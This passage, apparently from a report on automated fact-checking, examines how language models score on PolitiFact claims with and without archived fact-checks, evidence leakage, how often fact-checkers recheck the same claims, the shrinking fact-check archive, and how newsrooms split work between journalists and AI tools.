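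Full Fact still follows its rule in the sense that matters to its readers, because it grades chatbots' answers but does not publish them as verdicts. In August 2026, it still said chatbots could not replace fact-checkers. Its original reason for the rule now looks too broad, because current models can often answer correctly when good evidence is online. A better reason is that a wrong answer can look just like a right one. A journalist who has to check every answer in full saves little time on the verdict, though the sources the model found may still be useful.

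### What better models could fix

Better models should be able to choose better questions and notice when a claim's truth depends on the time period or on a definition. Some of the remaining failures have more to do with ordinary software. In the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, the organisers collected about 1,019 web addresses per claim but could extract text from only 593 of them. The winner of the 2026 contest used a better page-reading tool and got 24% more text about the written part of the claims.

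Models could also get better at recognising when the evidence is insufficient. This would help a newsroom more than a few extra points of accuracy, because journalists would know which claims still need their attention. The contests give teams little incentive to work on this, since claims with insufficient evidence are so rare in them that some teams left the label out.

No model can retrieve evidence that nobody has published. In the 2025 AVeriTeC set, fact-checkers consulted an expert on 30% of the claims. The expert's answer was probably often available elsewhere, since written evidence played a part in 89% of the checks and at most 11% relied entirely on other kinds of evidence. The share in daily work could be quite different, because the annotators dropped claims on which they could not agree, and evidence that appeared only after a claim was made did not count.

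The problem is worst in the first hours after an event, when there may be no reliable report and several wrong ones. A good model could correctly answer "not enough evidence" at that point, but someone would still have to gather the evidence, for example by phoning the airline to ask about the window.

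## How far earlier verdicts reach, and what a model gains from them

An earlier fact-check should make a verdict much easier to reach. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much easier by giving language models the same claims with and without PolitiFact's articles.

### The same claims with and without the articles

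DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. In the first version of the test, each model was given only the claim and the name of the person or website that made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer that it lacked enough information. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's figures of 0.1 to 0.3 come from this version.

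In the second version, the model also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The team used GPT-3.5 to summarise 24,451 articles and stored the summaries as embeddings. For each claim, a program fetched the three, six or nine closest summaries and added them to the prompt. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models. Random guessing would score about 0.16.

| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
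|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. The average is high partly because most models started with low scores. GPT-4o with web search, which started at 0.76, gained only 21%.

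Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did little better than ordinary ones when given only the claim. The average gain was 0.06, and one Gemini model scored 0.03 lower. This makes sense, because longer reasoning doesn't supply facts the model lacks, such as a state's budget in 2011.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did slightly worse with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it probably made little use of search results. GPT-4o included a link in 64% of its answers, and about 72% of those answers (46% of the total) linked to the PolitiFact article that had settled the claim. Much of GPT-4o's apparent fact-checking was therefore claim matching through a search engine.

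The links went mostly to sites with high reliability ratings, but also to sites that Democrats share more than Republicans do, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. This measure is based on who shares a site on Twitter, not on the accuracy of its articles, so it doesn't show that the verdicts were biased. A newsroom that wants readers from both parties to trust it might still want to know about this difference in sharing.

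### What a score of 0.90 means here

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. A model that received the right summary only had to recognise it and copy the label, so 0.90 measures how well the whole system looks up a verdict. It would help to compare this score with that of a program that copied the label from the closest summary without using a language model. The right summary was the closest one for at least half of the claims, and probably for many more.

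The models did not always copy the label. With six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.84, so the labels it chose were nearly always right, but it declined to label some claims. The models declined on roughly one claim in ten, although the right summary was missing for only about one in forty. GPT-4o with web search recognised only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims. It probably labelled most of the others "False", an error that would matter little to most readers.

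The program found the right summary among its top three results for 96% of claims, and among its top six for 98%. The search was easier than it would be in a newsroom, because people who repeat a claim usually change the words. Here the program searched with PolitiFact's own wording of the claim, and the summary described an article about that exact wording.

A bigger limitation is that the archive contained an article on every claim, as in the SemEval matching test. When the search missed that article, the safe answer was "not enough information", but the models often gave a label anyway. The search failed too rarely to measure this well, but it would fail often in a newsroom, where many claims have no earlier fact-check.

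All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger. Better models would probably narrow the gap between the two columns, partly because they are better at searching. But if they narrow it by finding PolitiFact's article, they still depend on an earlier verdict. A fairer test of a new model uses recent events and evidence with known dates. *LiveFact* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-5.2 on news from November 2025. The model marked 83% of 1,390 fake claims as fake when the evidence explicitly contradicted them, and its errors came mostly from excessive caution. That is a good result, but it covers only false claims for which someone had already published a contradiction.

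### Posts instead of tidy claims

In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 1,000 social media posts in ten languages from the MultiClaim collection. An embedding model found the 50 closest fact-checks for each post. A language model then removed the irrelevant ones, summarised the rest and predicted whether the post was true, false or unverifiable.

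In one example, a post blamed a vaccine for killing 50 million people during the 1918 flu. The system found fact-checks explaining that no flu vaccine existed at the time. It also found a true but unrelated one about people facing jail for not wearing masks, and correctly set it aside.

Without any fact-checks, Mistral Large had a macro F1 of 0.27 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.30. A program that always answered "false" would have scored higher, at 0.31, because 880 of the 1,000 posts were false. With fact-checks, Mistral Large reached 0.63 and Llama 0.53. Both scores are still well below 0.90, even though the models chose from three labels instead of six.

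Matching explains part of the difference. The right fact-check was among the first ten results for 76% of the posts, compared with 96% among the first three for PolitiFact's claims. Mistral Large, used as a filter, then removed 90% of the irrelevant fact-checks but also 15% of the relevant ones, which lowered the 76% to 70%. The rare labels, true (55 posts) and unverifiable (65), also pull down the macro F1.

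Every one of these posts had a matching fact-check, and Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that the system may struggle when there is none.

### When the evidence contains the answer

Claim matching is meant to find earlier fact-checks so they can be used again, but in a test of verdict prediction, using one is a flaw called leakage, because it gives the system the answer. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) count evidence as leaked if it contains information that existed only after someone had verified the claim.

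MultiFC is a large dataset that combines claims from 26 fact-checking sites with evidence from Google searches. An automatic search for evidence that leaked an earlier verdict flagged 69.7% of the dataset's 16,244 false or misleading claims, because their evidence either linked to a fact-checking article or used a telltale phrase. A manual check of 100 of the remaining claims found 32 more leaks. After adjusting for missed leaks and a few false alarms, the true share was probably a little over three quarters.

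Excluding fact-checking sites from the search would not have solved the problem, because other websites repeat a fact-check's conclusion once it is published. One claim, for example, was that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his entire estate to an LGBT group. The evidence included a Pinterest page that repeated the claim with the words "Fake news reports" in front of it.

The leaks made a large difference to the scores. Glockner and colleagues trained a model on the evidence and tested it on PolitiFact's claims. Its macro F1 was 0.60 on claims with leaked evidence and 0.26 on the others. It also scored 0.60 on the leaked group when given only the evidence, so it could reach that score without checking the claim.

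DeVerna and colleagues avoided this confusion by stating that their summaries came from PolitiFact. Their 0.90 is a fair score for looking up a verdict, though not for reaching a new one. The 0.76 for GPT-4o with web search is harder to interpret because it combines both tasks.

A page published after the claim can also reveal the answer without mentioning a fact-check. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) dated the evidence in AVeriTeC. Despite AVeriTeC's safeguards against leaks, 19% of the evidence with a reliable date was newer than the claim it concerned. Lu and Setiawan gave a model, Qwen3 14B, either all the evidence or only what they could date to before the claim, and asked it whether the claim was supported or refuted.

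| Claims | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evidence found (1,152) | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| No earlier evidence found (1,361) | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All (2,513) | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Only the 3.1-point difference in the first row can be due to hindsight in the strict sense. In the second row, the model went from having no evidence to having some, so it would have improved anyway. Even the 3.1 points may be too high, because the team discarded many pages it could not date. On another dataset, QuanTemp++, where almost all the evidence was older than the claims, the difference disappeared. Evidence published after a claim is therefore a problem in particular datasets, and a fairly small one compared with leaked fact-checks.

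A model can also label a claim correctly because its training data covered how the story ended. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen claims without any evidence, first as written and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. It recognised 42% of the true claims as written and 13% with placeholders. For example, it rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true, but rejected it once the names were replaced. Replacing names also makes a claim vaguer, so some drop was likely in any case. But GPT-2-XL, which was trained before nearly all of these events, accepted more of the true claims with placeholders. This suggests that memorised information explains most of Qwen's drop, and a model has no such information about a claim made this morning.

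### When nobody has contradicted the claim yet

One false claim was that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Newspapers would probably have reported this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine makers weren't killing sharks. PolitiFact refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil extracted from sharks.

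Glockner and colleagues read PolitiFact and Snopes fact-checks of 100 such claims to see how the journalists had refuted them. They left out 25 claims that depended on pictures, scams or impostor messages. The other 75 divided as follows.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| They traced its reasoning to a source and showed that the reasoning failed | 35 |
| They traced it to a source nobody should trust, such as satire | 14 |
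| They found evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 |
| They found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| They relied on experts' statements | 1 |

Fact-checkers refuted only about a quarter of the claims with evidence that directly contradicted them, which is the kind of evidence most verdict-prediction systems were looking for. For about two thirds, they had to know where the claim came from. For example, a rumour that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article, and a picture that supposedly showed Dutch people protesting against COVID-19 rules came from a protest about gas extraction. An accurate description of that protest refutes the claim about the picture only if one knows that both concern the same event.

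This is a strong argument against programs that only search for text contradicting the claim. It is weaker against current search agents, which can look for a claim's first appearance and trace it to a satirical site or a misread law. The sample is also small and comes from two American organisations that mostly deal with English-language rumours. But even a very good agent would have to repeat the journalist's work, which takes longer than looking up an existing fact-check.

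Once published, the journalist's article supplies the missing evidence, and anyone who then sees the shark claim can refute it in seconds. This is why an archive helps models so much, and why scores on old claims are a poor guide to performance on new ones.

### How often fact-checkers check the same claim

Fact-checkers could use an archive to answer a large share of incoming claims if the same claims kept recurring. The evidence from published fact-checks is discouraging at first sight. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%, had a match at PolitiFact.

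The count is approximate because a program matched the claims by comparing words. In *Matching claims* (2023), an appendix by Lee, Xiong and colleagues, the program had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.69 on claims that people had matched by hand. Its false matches and misses roughly cancel out, and correcting for both gives about 810 matches, or 7%.

Overlap depends greatly on which organisations are compared. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report in *Matching claims for the four fact checkers* that 9.6% of the claims about the United States checked by the British-based Logically had a match at PolitiFact. The figure was under 1% for the Australian Associated Press because it mostly covers Australia. A newsroom may therefore gain very little from adding a foreign archive to its search.

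In *Lost in Translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for claims that had been fact-checked more than once, using fact-checks from around the world in 95 languages. They turned each claim into an embedding, linked claims that were similar enough, and treated each linked set as one claim. By this method, 11.7% of the fact-checks, or more than 21,000, covered the same claim as at least one other.

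The first fact-check in each group had nothing earlier to match, so their description of all of these as fact-checks of a claim that someone had already checked overstates the repetition. The groups contained 2.5 fact-checks on average, so about 60% of the fact-checks in them came after another one. An archive could therefore have supplied an earlier verdict for about 7% of all the fact-checks, which is close to the corrected figure for Snopes and PolitiFact.

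The result also depends on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. The share of fact-checks that belonged to a group was 7.1% when the minimum cosine similarity was 0.9, and 32.4% when it was 0.8. Quelle and colleagues chose 0.875 after checking samples by hand. At that level, the two least similar claims in a group were about different things in 7 of 100 groups. A threshold of 0.8 would group more real repeats, but also many claims that merely share a topic.

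About a third of the repeated claims appeared in more than one language, and four fifths of those stayed within one language family. Fact-checkers often don't notice such repeats. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) found 1,070 articles that debunked a claim another recognised fact-checker had already debunked. The paper suggests that fact-checkers rarely search in several languages because doing so takes too long.

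Repeats were more common for some subjects than others. Claims with several fact-checks mentioned Thunberg, Soros and ivermectin far more often than claims with only one, which more often included the words "school", "teacher" and "tax". So an archive is likely to help a newsroom more with international conspiracy theories than with local education budgets.

These studies probably underestimate how useful an archive is, because they count only published articles. A journalist who finds a good fact-check of a rumour usually has no reason to write another, so the studies miss these successful searches. Newsrooms also choose claims partly because nobody has checked them yet.

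The studies also count each claim once, however many people repeat it. Suppose 100 false claims are going around and fact-checkers have already checked seven of them. If those seven make up 400 of the 1,000 posts that people see, the archive covers 7% of the claims but 40% of the posts. Fact-checkers tend to pick popular claims, so the archive probably covers a larger share of posts than of claims, but none of these studies measured the share of posts.

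### Whether the verdicts agree

Reusing a verdict is safe only if another fact-checker would have reached the same one. Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 of the 749 matching claims, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a label that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
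| The articles focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked before there was enough evidence | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was over a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, later a presidential candidate, wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Social media posts turned this into a statement about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated the posts' claim "Mostly True" because it thought that was what Carson had meant, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because "anyone" could include any American.

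Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree very well, which seems right if the question is whether fact-checkers contradict each other. Copying labels requires closer agreement, and a program that copied them would have trouble with several of the other groups. Snopes gave the label "False" to a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because their office budgets had gone up. A reader would learn the same facts from either article, despite the different labels.

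The 57 pairs of different claims are more dangerous. Snopes gave a "True" rating to the claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. PolitiFact gave a "False" rating to the claim that only one person died. The verdicts are consistent, but the program had matched the two claims, and copying the first verdict to the second claim would have labeled a false claim true.

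The 521 pairs whose ratings agreed may also include wrong matches. With a precision of 0.75, about 190 of the 749 matches would be wrong, and Lee and colleagues looked for wrong matches only where the ratings differed. Most of the claims that fact-checkers publish on are false, so two unrelated claims will often get the same label by chance, which raises the agreement rate.

The 13 remaining cases are due to timing. In April 2021, Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False" and cited the Snopes article. A system that had stored the first verdict would then have been out of date.

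### The share of claims an archive can answer

How many claims a matching system can handle depends on how many have already been fact-checked and how often the system finds those fact-checks.

share answered = share already checked × hit rate

The table applies the formula with two hit rates, 0.76 from the social media posts and 0.96 from PolitiFact's own wording. The 7% comes from the studies of published fact-checks. The 32% is Quelle and colleagues' result with their loosest reported threshold, and it is probably too high for such claims. The 50% is an invented figure for a tipline during a crisis, when many people forward the same few rumours.

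| Share already checked | Hit rate 0.76 | Hit rate 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 32% | 24% | 31% |
| 50% | 38% | 48% |
| 100%, as in the tests | 76% | 96% |

Better matching helps little when few claims have an earlier fact-check. If 7% of claims have one, raising the hit rate from 0.76 to 0.96 lets a system answer between one and two more claims per hundred. Doubling the share of claims already checked would let it answer at least five more. The same increase in hit rate matters more on the tipline, where it lets the system answer ten more claims per hundred.

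The same reasoning puts the results of DeVerna and colleagues in proportion. GPT-4o chose the right label for 86% of claims with the summaries and 27% without them. If c is the share of claims with an article in the archive, a rough estimate of its overall accuracy is:

accuracy = c × 0.86 + (1 − c) × 0.27

This gives 86% with an article for every claim, about 57% with articles for half of them, and 31% with articles for 7%. The estimate assumes that irrelevant summaries do no harm when the right one is missing. It also uses an old model, and a current search agent would do much better on the claims without an article. As models improve at reaching new verdicts, the archive will matter less for accuracy, though using it will still be faster and its verdicts will be easier to check.

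Earlier fact-checks can be useful even if they cover only a small share of claims, as long as the answer comes early. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* cites research that found over half the spread of some viral claims happened within ten minutes of posting. A journalist could plausibly have a fact-check ready by then only if it already existed.

This only works if the archive is up to date. In the data from Quelle and colleagues, 56% of the links between matching fact-checks joined articles published within a week of each other, and 68% joined articles published within three weeks. An archive that takes a week to add new articles would miss more than half of these links. Some matching articles were published so close together that the second journalist had probably started before the first article appeared. In those cases, a shared list of claims that colleagues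 are currently checking would help more than an archive.

### Who keeps the archive up to date

An archive grows only if people keep writing fact-checks, and fewer organisations now do so. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 fact-checking projects active worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. It was the first year in the lab's records in which closures outnumbered openings by three to one.

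Money is the main reason. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in early 2025. When the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed more than 100 fact-checkers, three quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. Logically's fact-checking arm stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

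The number of fact-checking projects has fallen 6% from its peak but is still more than twice what it was in 2016. The real loss may be larger, because the count gives a small local project the same weight as a major one. The *Washington Post*, for example, dropped its Fact Checker column in 2025 after almost 20 years. For anyone planning a matching system, the number of new fact-checks per year would be a better measure. The remaining projects work in 70 languages, so many languages have no fact-check archive of their own.

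Programs also need a way to find the articles. Since 2015, many fact-checkers have added ClaimReview markup to their pages. Readers don't see it, but it labels the claim, the fact-checker, the date and the verdict for programs. Google used it to show the claim and the verdict in its search results. According to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*, fact-checkers had produced over 200,000 fact-checks with the system, and people in the European Union had seen fact-checks 120 million times in six months of 2024.

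In June 2025, Google announced that it was retiring this display along with several others that it described as lesser-used. In September, it also removed ClaimReview from Search Console, its service that shows website owners how their pages do in search. Poynter (2025) reported that the decision puzzled fact-checkers, including those at PolitiFact and Argentina's Chequeado. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* reproduces a Google spokesperson's comments that the change would not affect the pages' ranking or traffic.

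Readers no longer see the display, but programs can still use the markup through a separate Google service that lets software search fact-checks by their ClaimReview data. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) was still collecting claims through it in January 2026, from PolitiFact, India's Alt News and others. Fact-checkers may stop adding the markup now that it no longer makes their articles stand out in search results, especially since money is short and the work mainly benefits other people's software.

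Losing the markup would be inconvenient but not disastrous. It was never complete. Quelle and colleagues found that Google's data left out many recognised fact-checkers, so they collected articles directly from the organisations' websites and guessed the claim from the headline where the markup was missing. DeVerna and colleagues also built their archive from PolitiFact's ordinary web pages. A current language model can pick out the claim, date and verdict from a page more reliably than a rule about headlines. But someone would still have to keep track of more than 400 websites and notice when one corrects a verdict.

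## How journalists and software divide the work

In most of the newsrooms studied, software monitors, transcribes and translates, and journalists decide the verdict. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals on five continents in June and July 2024 and asked each to talk through a claim they had recently worked on. For *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe*, Cuartielles (2026) interviewed 20 people at 19 organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece at about the same time. The table combines their findings.

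| Stage | What software does | What journalists do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitors social media and debates, flags factual claims, groups similar questions from readers | Choose what to check, often at a meeting |
| Gathering evidence | Transcribes, translates, summarises long documents, traces pictures | Judge the sources, contact officials and experts |
| Reaching a verdict | Estimates whether a picture or recording is AI-generated | Decide, often as a group |
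| Writing and publishing | Edits and shortens text, drafts video scripts, sends existing fact-checks to readers who ask | Set out the argument and link to the evidence |

Most of the tools did one thing, such as spotting automated Twitter accounts, so fact-checkers moved between many of them. Fact-checking also involves people in different jobs, including the editors, copy editors, data researchers and social media managers described in earlier interviews by Juneja and Mitra. A tool that saves one of them time can create work for another.

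### Cheap errors and expensive ones

Six of the ten people in Warren and colleagues' study used AI tools to find claims, and most of them had given little thought to how the tools worked. This mattered little because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few seconds of reading. A Nigerian journalist was able to use Full Fact's debate tool sensibly with only a rough theory of how it worked. He had noticed that it mostly flagged sentences with figures or with words like "highest" and "lowest".

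Missed claims are harder to catch than wrong suggestions, because journalists see what the tool suggests but not what it passes over. A single missed claim does little harm, but a consistent pattern of them may do more. If the tool regularly passes over vague statements, or claims that matter mostly to a minority, the newsroom's selection becomes biased without anyone noticing.

Fact-checkers were much stricter about evidence and wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the original video. To check a claim about migration, a Polish fact-checker would go to the migration authorities and perhaps ask them for a statement. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news reports because "media will provide interpretation". Most systems for predicting verdicts rely on the sources these fact-checkers avoid, including news articles, Wikipedia and older fact-checks.

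Secondary sources are still useful. RealTiCheck became more accurate when Arya and colleagues restricted it to mainstream news, so news reports can be a good guide to the verdict. But a fact-checker also has to show readers the evidence, and ten articles that repeat a ministry's figure are weaker evidence than the ministry's own table. Earlier fact-checks are more useful than most other secondary sources because they usually link to their evidence, so a journalist who finds a match can go straight to the original documents.

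Six of the ten had bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence. For example, ChatGPT had given the Ukrainian journalist's team wrong answers about Ukrainian public figures. Chatbots did better when the journalist supplied the source. The director of a Polish organisation uploaded long documents to ChatGPT and asked questions about them. This is safer because the answer should be in a document the journalist chose and can open. These were 2024 chatbots, and current ones are much better at searching.

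Language and cost also affected which tools people used. Transcription tools failed on the Nigerian journalist's accent, while an Argentine fact-checker praised a tool made in Argentina. Several people could not afford paid tools. A fact-checker in Poland avoided paid tools on principle, because readers who wanted to repeat a check would not have access to them.

### Retracing a suggested verdict

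Fact-checkers want their readers to be able to repeat a check step by step, down to which page of a report to open. They want software to show its steps too, including which sources it searched, what search terms it used, why it chose one document over another, and which passage supports the verdict. One American journalist gave the example of a tool explaining that it had searched an account's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. But when the same journalist once followed a tool's link to an explanation, it led to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning.

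Fact-checkers learn very little from a percentage. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a warning that a report's author had often had papers retracted. Pablo Hernández of the Spanish organisation Maldita.es, talking about programs that detect AI-generated pictures, told Cuartielles that "we cannot say that something is 80% or 90% false". Those programs' percentages estimate the likelihood that software made the picture, not how false the claim is, so a newsroom that copied the number into a rating would confuse the two.

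Warren and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe what the model really did. Three would have accepted a simplified account they could show to readers. The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A journalist can open the sources an explanation cites and check whether they support the verdict, however the model found them. But checking them won't reveal what the model left out, such as the later rise in emissions in Morgan Griffith's case. A log of every search and page opened would help, and ordinary software can keep one without relying on the model's own account.

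Some newer systems, such as the search agent from Chen and colleagues, are closer to what fact-checkers asked for because they keep a record as they search. Nobody has yet reported whether journalists find it easier to check such a record than to do the search themselves.

### Systems without a user

One reason for the mismatch is that many researchers did not say who their systems were for. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and noted who was supposed to use each system, how, and for what purpose. They found that 56% of the papers were vague about this. One of their examples is William Wang's paper on LIAR, the collection of claims that PolitiFact checked. Wang gives fighting misinformation as the motive but doesn't say who would use a classifier trained on the data or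 what they would do with the result.

Of the 100 papers, 22% clearly aimed to automate the whole job and 18% clearly aimed to assist fact-checkers. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included a search for evidence. Fact-checkers mainly find and explain evidence, so most of these papers proposed to replace them with programs that didn't do their main work.

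Research can be useful even if it isn't designed for a particular user. Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted papers as clear about their purpose if they openly pursued knowledge for its own sake, and the embeddings in today's claim-matching systems came from general work on language. But when a paper's purpose is vague, nobody can test whether the system serves it. A social media moderator might want a quick label for a million posts, while a journalist wants three good documents about one claim. A higher benchmark score doesn't show which of them the system would help.

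Researchers' aims seem to have changed since. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) applied the same categories to 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. Only 7.8% aimed for full automation, while 27.5% aimed to assist fact-checkers. More papers than before also aimed to write justifications for verdicts, which is closer to what journalists asked for. The size of the change is uncertain because a program sorted the newer papers, and its F1 scores on papers labelled by people were only 0.50 for full automation and 0.57 for assisting fact-checkers. The newer papers were also not chosen for being highly cited. Still, the share aiming to replace human fact-checkers fell from 24% to 3.9%, which is probably too large a drop to be caused by sorting errors.

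### What fact-checkers reported in 2026

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* has the best recent figures on how fact-checkers use software. The network surveyed its members in February 2026 about 2025, and more than three quarters of them responded, a total of 141 organisations in 71 countries.

| | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Had integrated AI tools into their work | 53.3% |
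| Had tested AI tools without adopting them | 27.7% |
| Used AI for research or gathering information | 77.4% |
| Used AI for translation | 55.5% |
| Used AI for writing or editing | 30.7% |
| Did not use AI at all | 5.1% |

A year earlier, 20% of the organisations surveyed did not use AI. More organisations used AI for research than said they had integrated it, so some use must be informal. Cuartielles found the same in 2024, when two organisations described individual fact-checkers trying out tools themselves. Half of the organisations surveyed now have formal guidelines for AI, up from 32%, but only 40% said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check.

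The survey has no category for claim matching, so an organisation with a chatbot that matches readers' questions to its archive could have counted it as research, audience engagement or something else. Four of the 19 organisations in Cuartielles's study had such a chatbot. One of them, Newtral in Spain, also had a program that looked for repeated claims. Matching is the kind of automation that best fits the way fact-checkers already work, but we don't know how common it is worldwide.

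73% of organisations expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, up from 66.9% the year before. The share that expected it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%, or eight organisations. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports similar views from 29 fact-checkers, who thought AI tools could add speed and scale but were biased and often missed the context.

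Fewer organisations expected AI to lead, even though the models had improved so much over the year. Fact-checkers may have learned the tools' weaknesses by using them. But they also have an interest in predicting that software will not take over their jobs, and they answered before the autumn 2026 models came out. The figures are therefore good evidence of fact-checkers' plans, but weaker evidence of what the software will be able to do.

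### Eighty-two photos overnight

Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, thinks this expectation is already out of date. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), he describes giving an AI agent 82 new photos from X and leaving it to work overnight. The photos were a mix of real and fake, and some had the wrong context. By morning, the agent had nearly finished a written check, with links, for every photo.

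One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified copies of the game's Xbox edition on the shelf behind them, and found the publisher's announcement that this edition would not reach shops until June 2005. It traced another picture, of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, to the original photograph from a film set, in which he wore a black T-shirt and a miniskirt.

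These checks are impressive and answer some of the complaints from 2024. The agent used primary sources, including the publisher's announcement and the original photograph, and a reader can retrace every step. Caulfield says many of the 82 checks relied on older fact-checks, sometimes of the same photo, which he considers normal because "most fact-checking is in fact rehashing". So part of the agent's work that night was claim matching, but it could also continue checking a claim when it found no match.

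The demonstration lacks a scored comparison. Caulfield read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but he doesn't report how many were wrong, how many real photos the agent labeled fake, or what a fact-checker would have concluded about the same set. He also chose the examples. Photos suit the method well because finding the original often settles the matter, whereas a claim about household income has no original to find. He writes that the output "requires human validation" but doesn't say how long that takes.

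That time matters a great deal for his forecast. He expects fact-checkers to thrive as a profession, but predicts that by mid-2027 all of them will be supervising a largely automated process that works in batches. If validating one check took two minutes, one person could do 82 in under three hours. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 14 hours, and the newsroom would need a second person. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. According to the article's summary, checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. Someone supervising an overnight batch did none of the work, so each check will take them more effort.

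Taken literally, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong. Some organisations used no AI in 2025, nearly half named cost as a barrier, and one in seven had a budget of $20,000 or less. But many of the larger newsrooms seem quite likely to work this way for pictures and viral rumours, because the software already exists and would save hours even if a person had to redo some of the checks.

### Who should decide the verdict

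Early developers left most verdicts to journalists, largely because programs could not judge claims reliably. That reason is getting weaker, and if an agent can do most of the research, it is less obvious why a person should still decide. Fact-checkers give several other reasons for leaving the verdict to a person.

*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) lists accountability, along with judgement and knowledge of context, among the things that AI can't easily reproduce. Lawsuits affected 20.4% of the organisations in the network's survey in 2025, and a newsroom that is sued has to explain how it reached its verdict and defend it, which it can't leave to a model. But editors already answer for articles that someone else researched. Accountability therefore requires a person who understands the evidence well enough to approve the verdict,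 but that person need not have found the evidence.

Human accountability is also less consistent than the argument implies. Stremlau and colleagues summarise research on members of a European fact-checking network, which found that how they correct errors depends more on each organisation's culture than on shared rules, and that no standard-setting body systematically supervises corrections. Journalists do make errors. Caulfield, in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, disputes PolitiFact's criticism of Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, for stating that physics is traditionally the first award at the Nobel ceremony. He argues that the statement was not a hallucination.

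Fact-checkers also cannot assume that readers insist on a human verdict. In an experiment reported in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026), 291 Americans saw headlines that either an AI system or people had supposedly checked. Participants trusted both about equally, though they thought people were better at piecing together evidence from several sources. This removes one argument for human verdicts, but it is not an argument for automatic ones, because equal trust is no evidence of equal accuracy.

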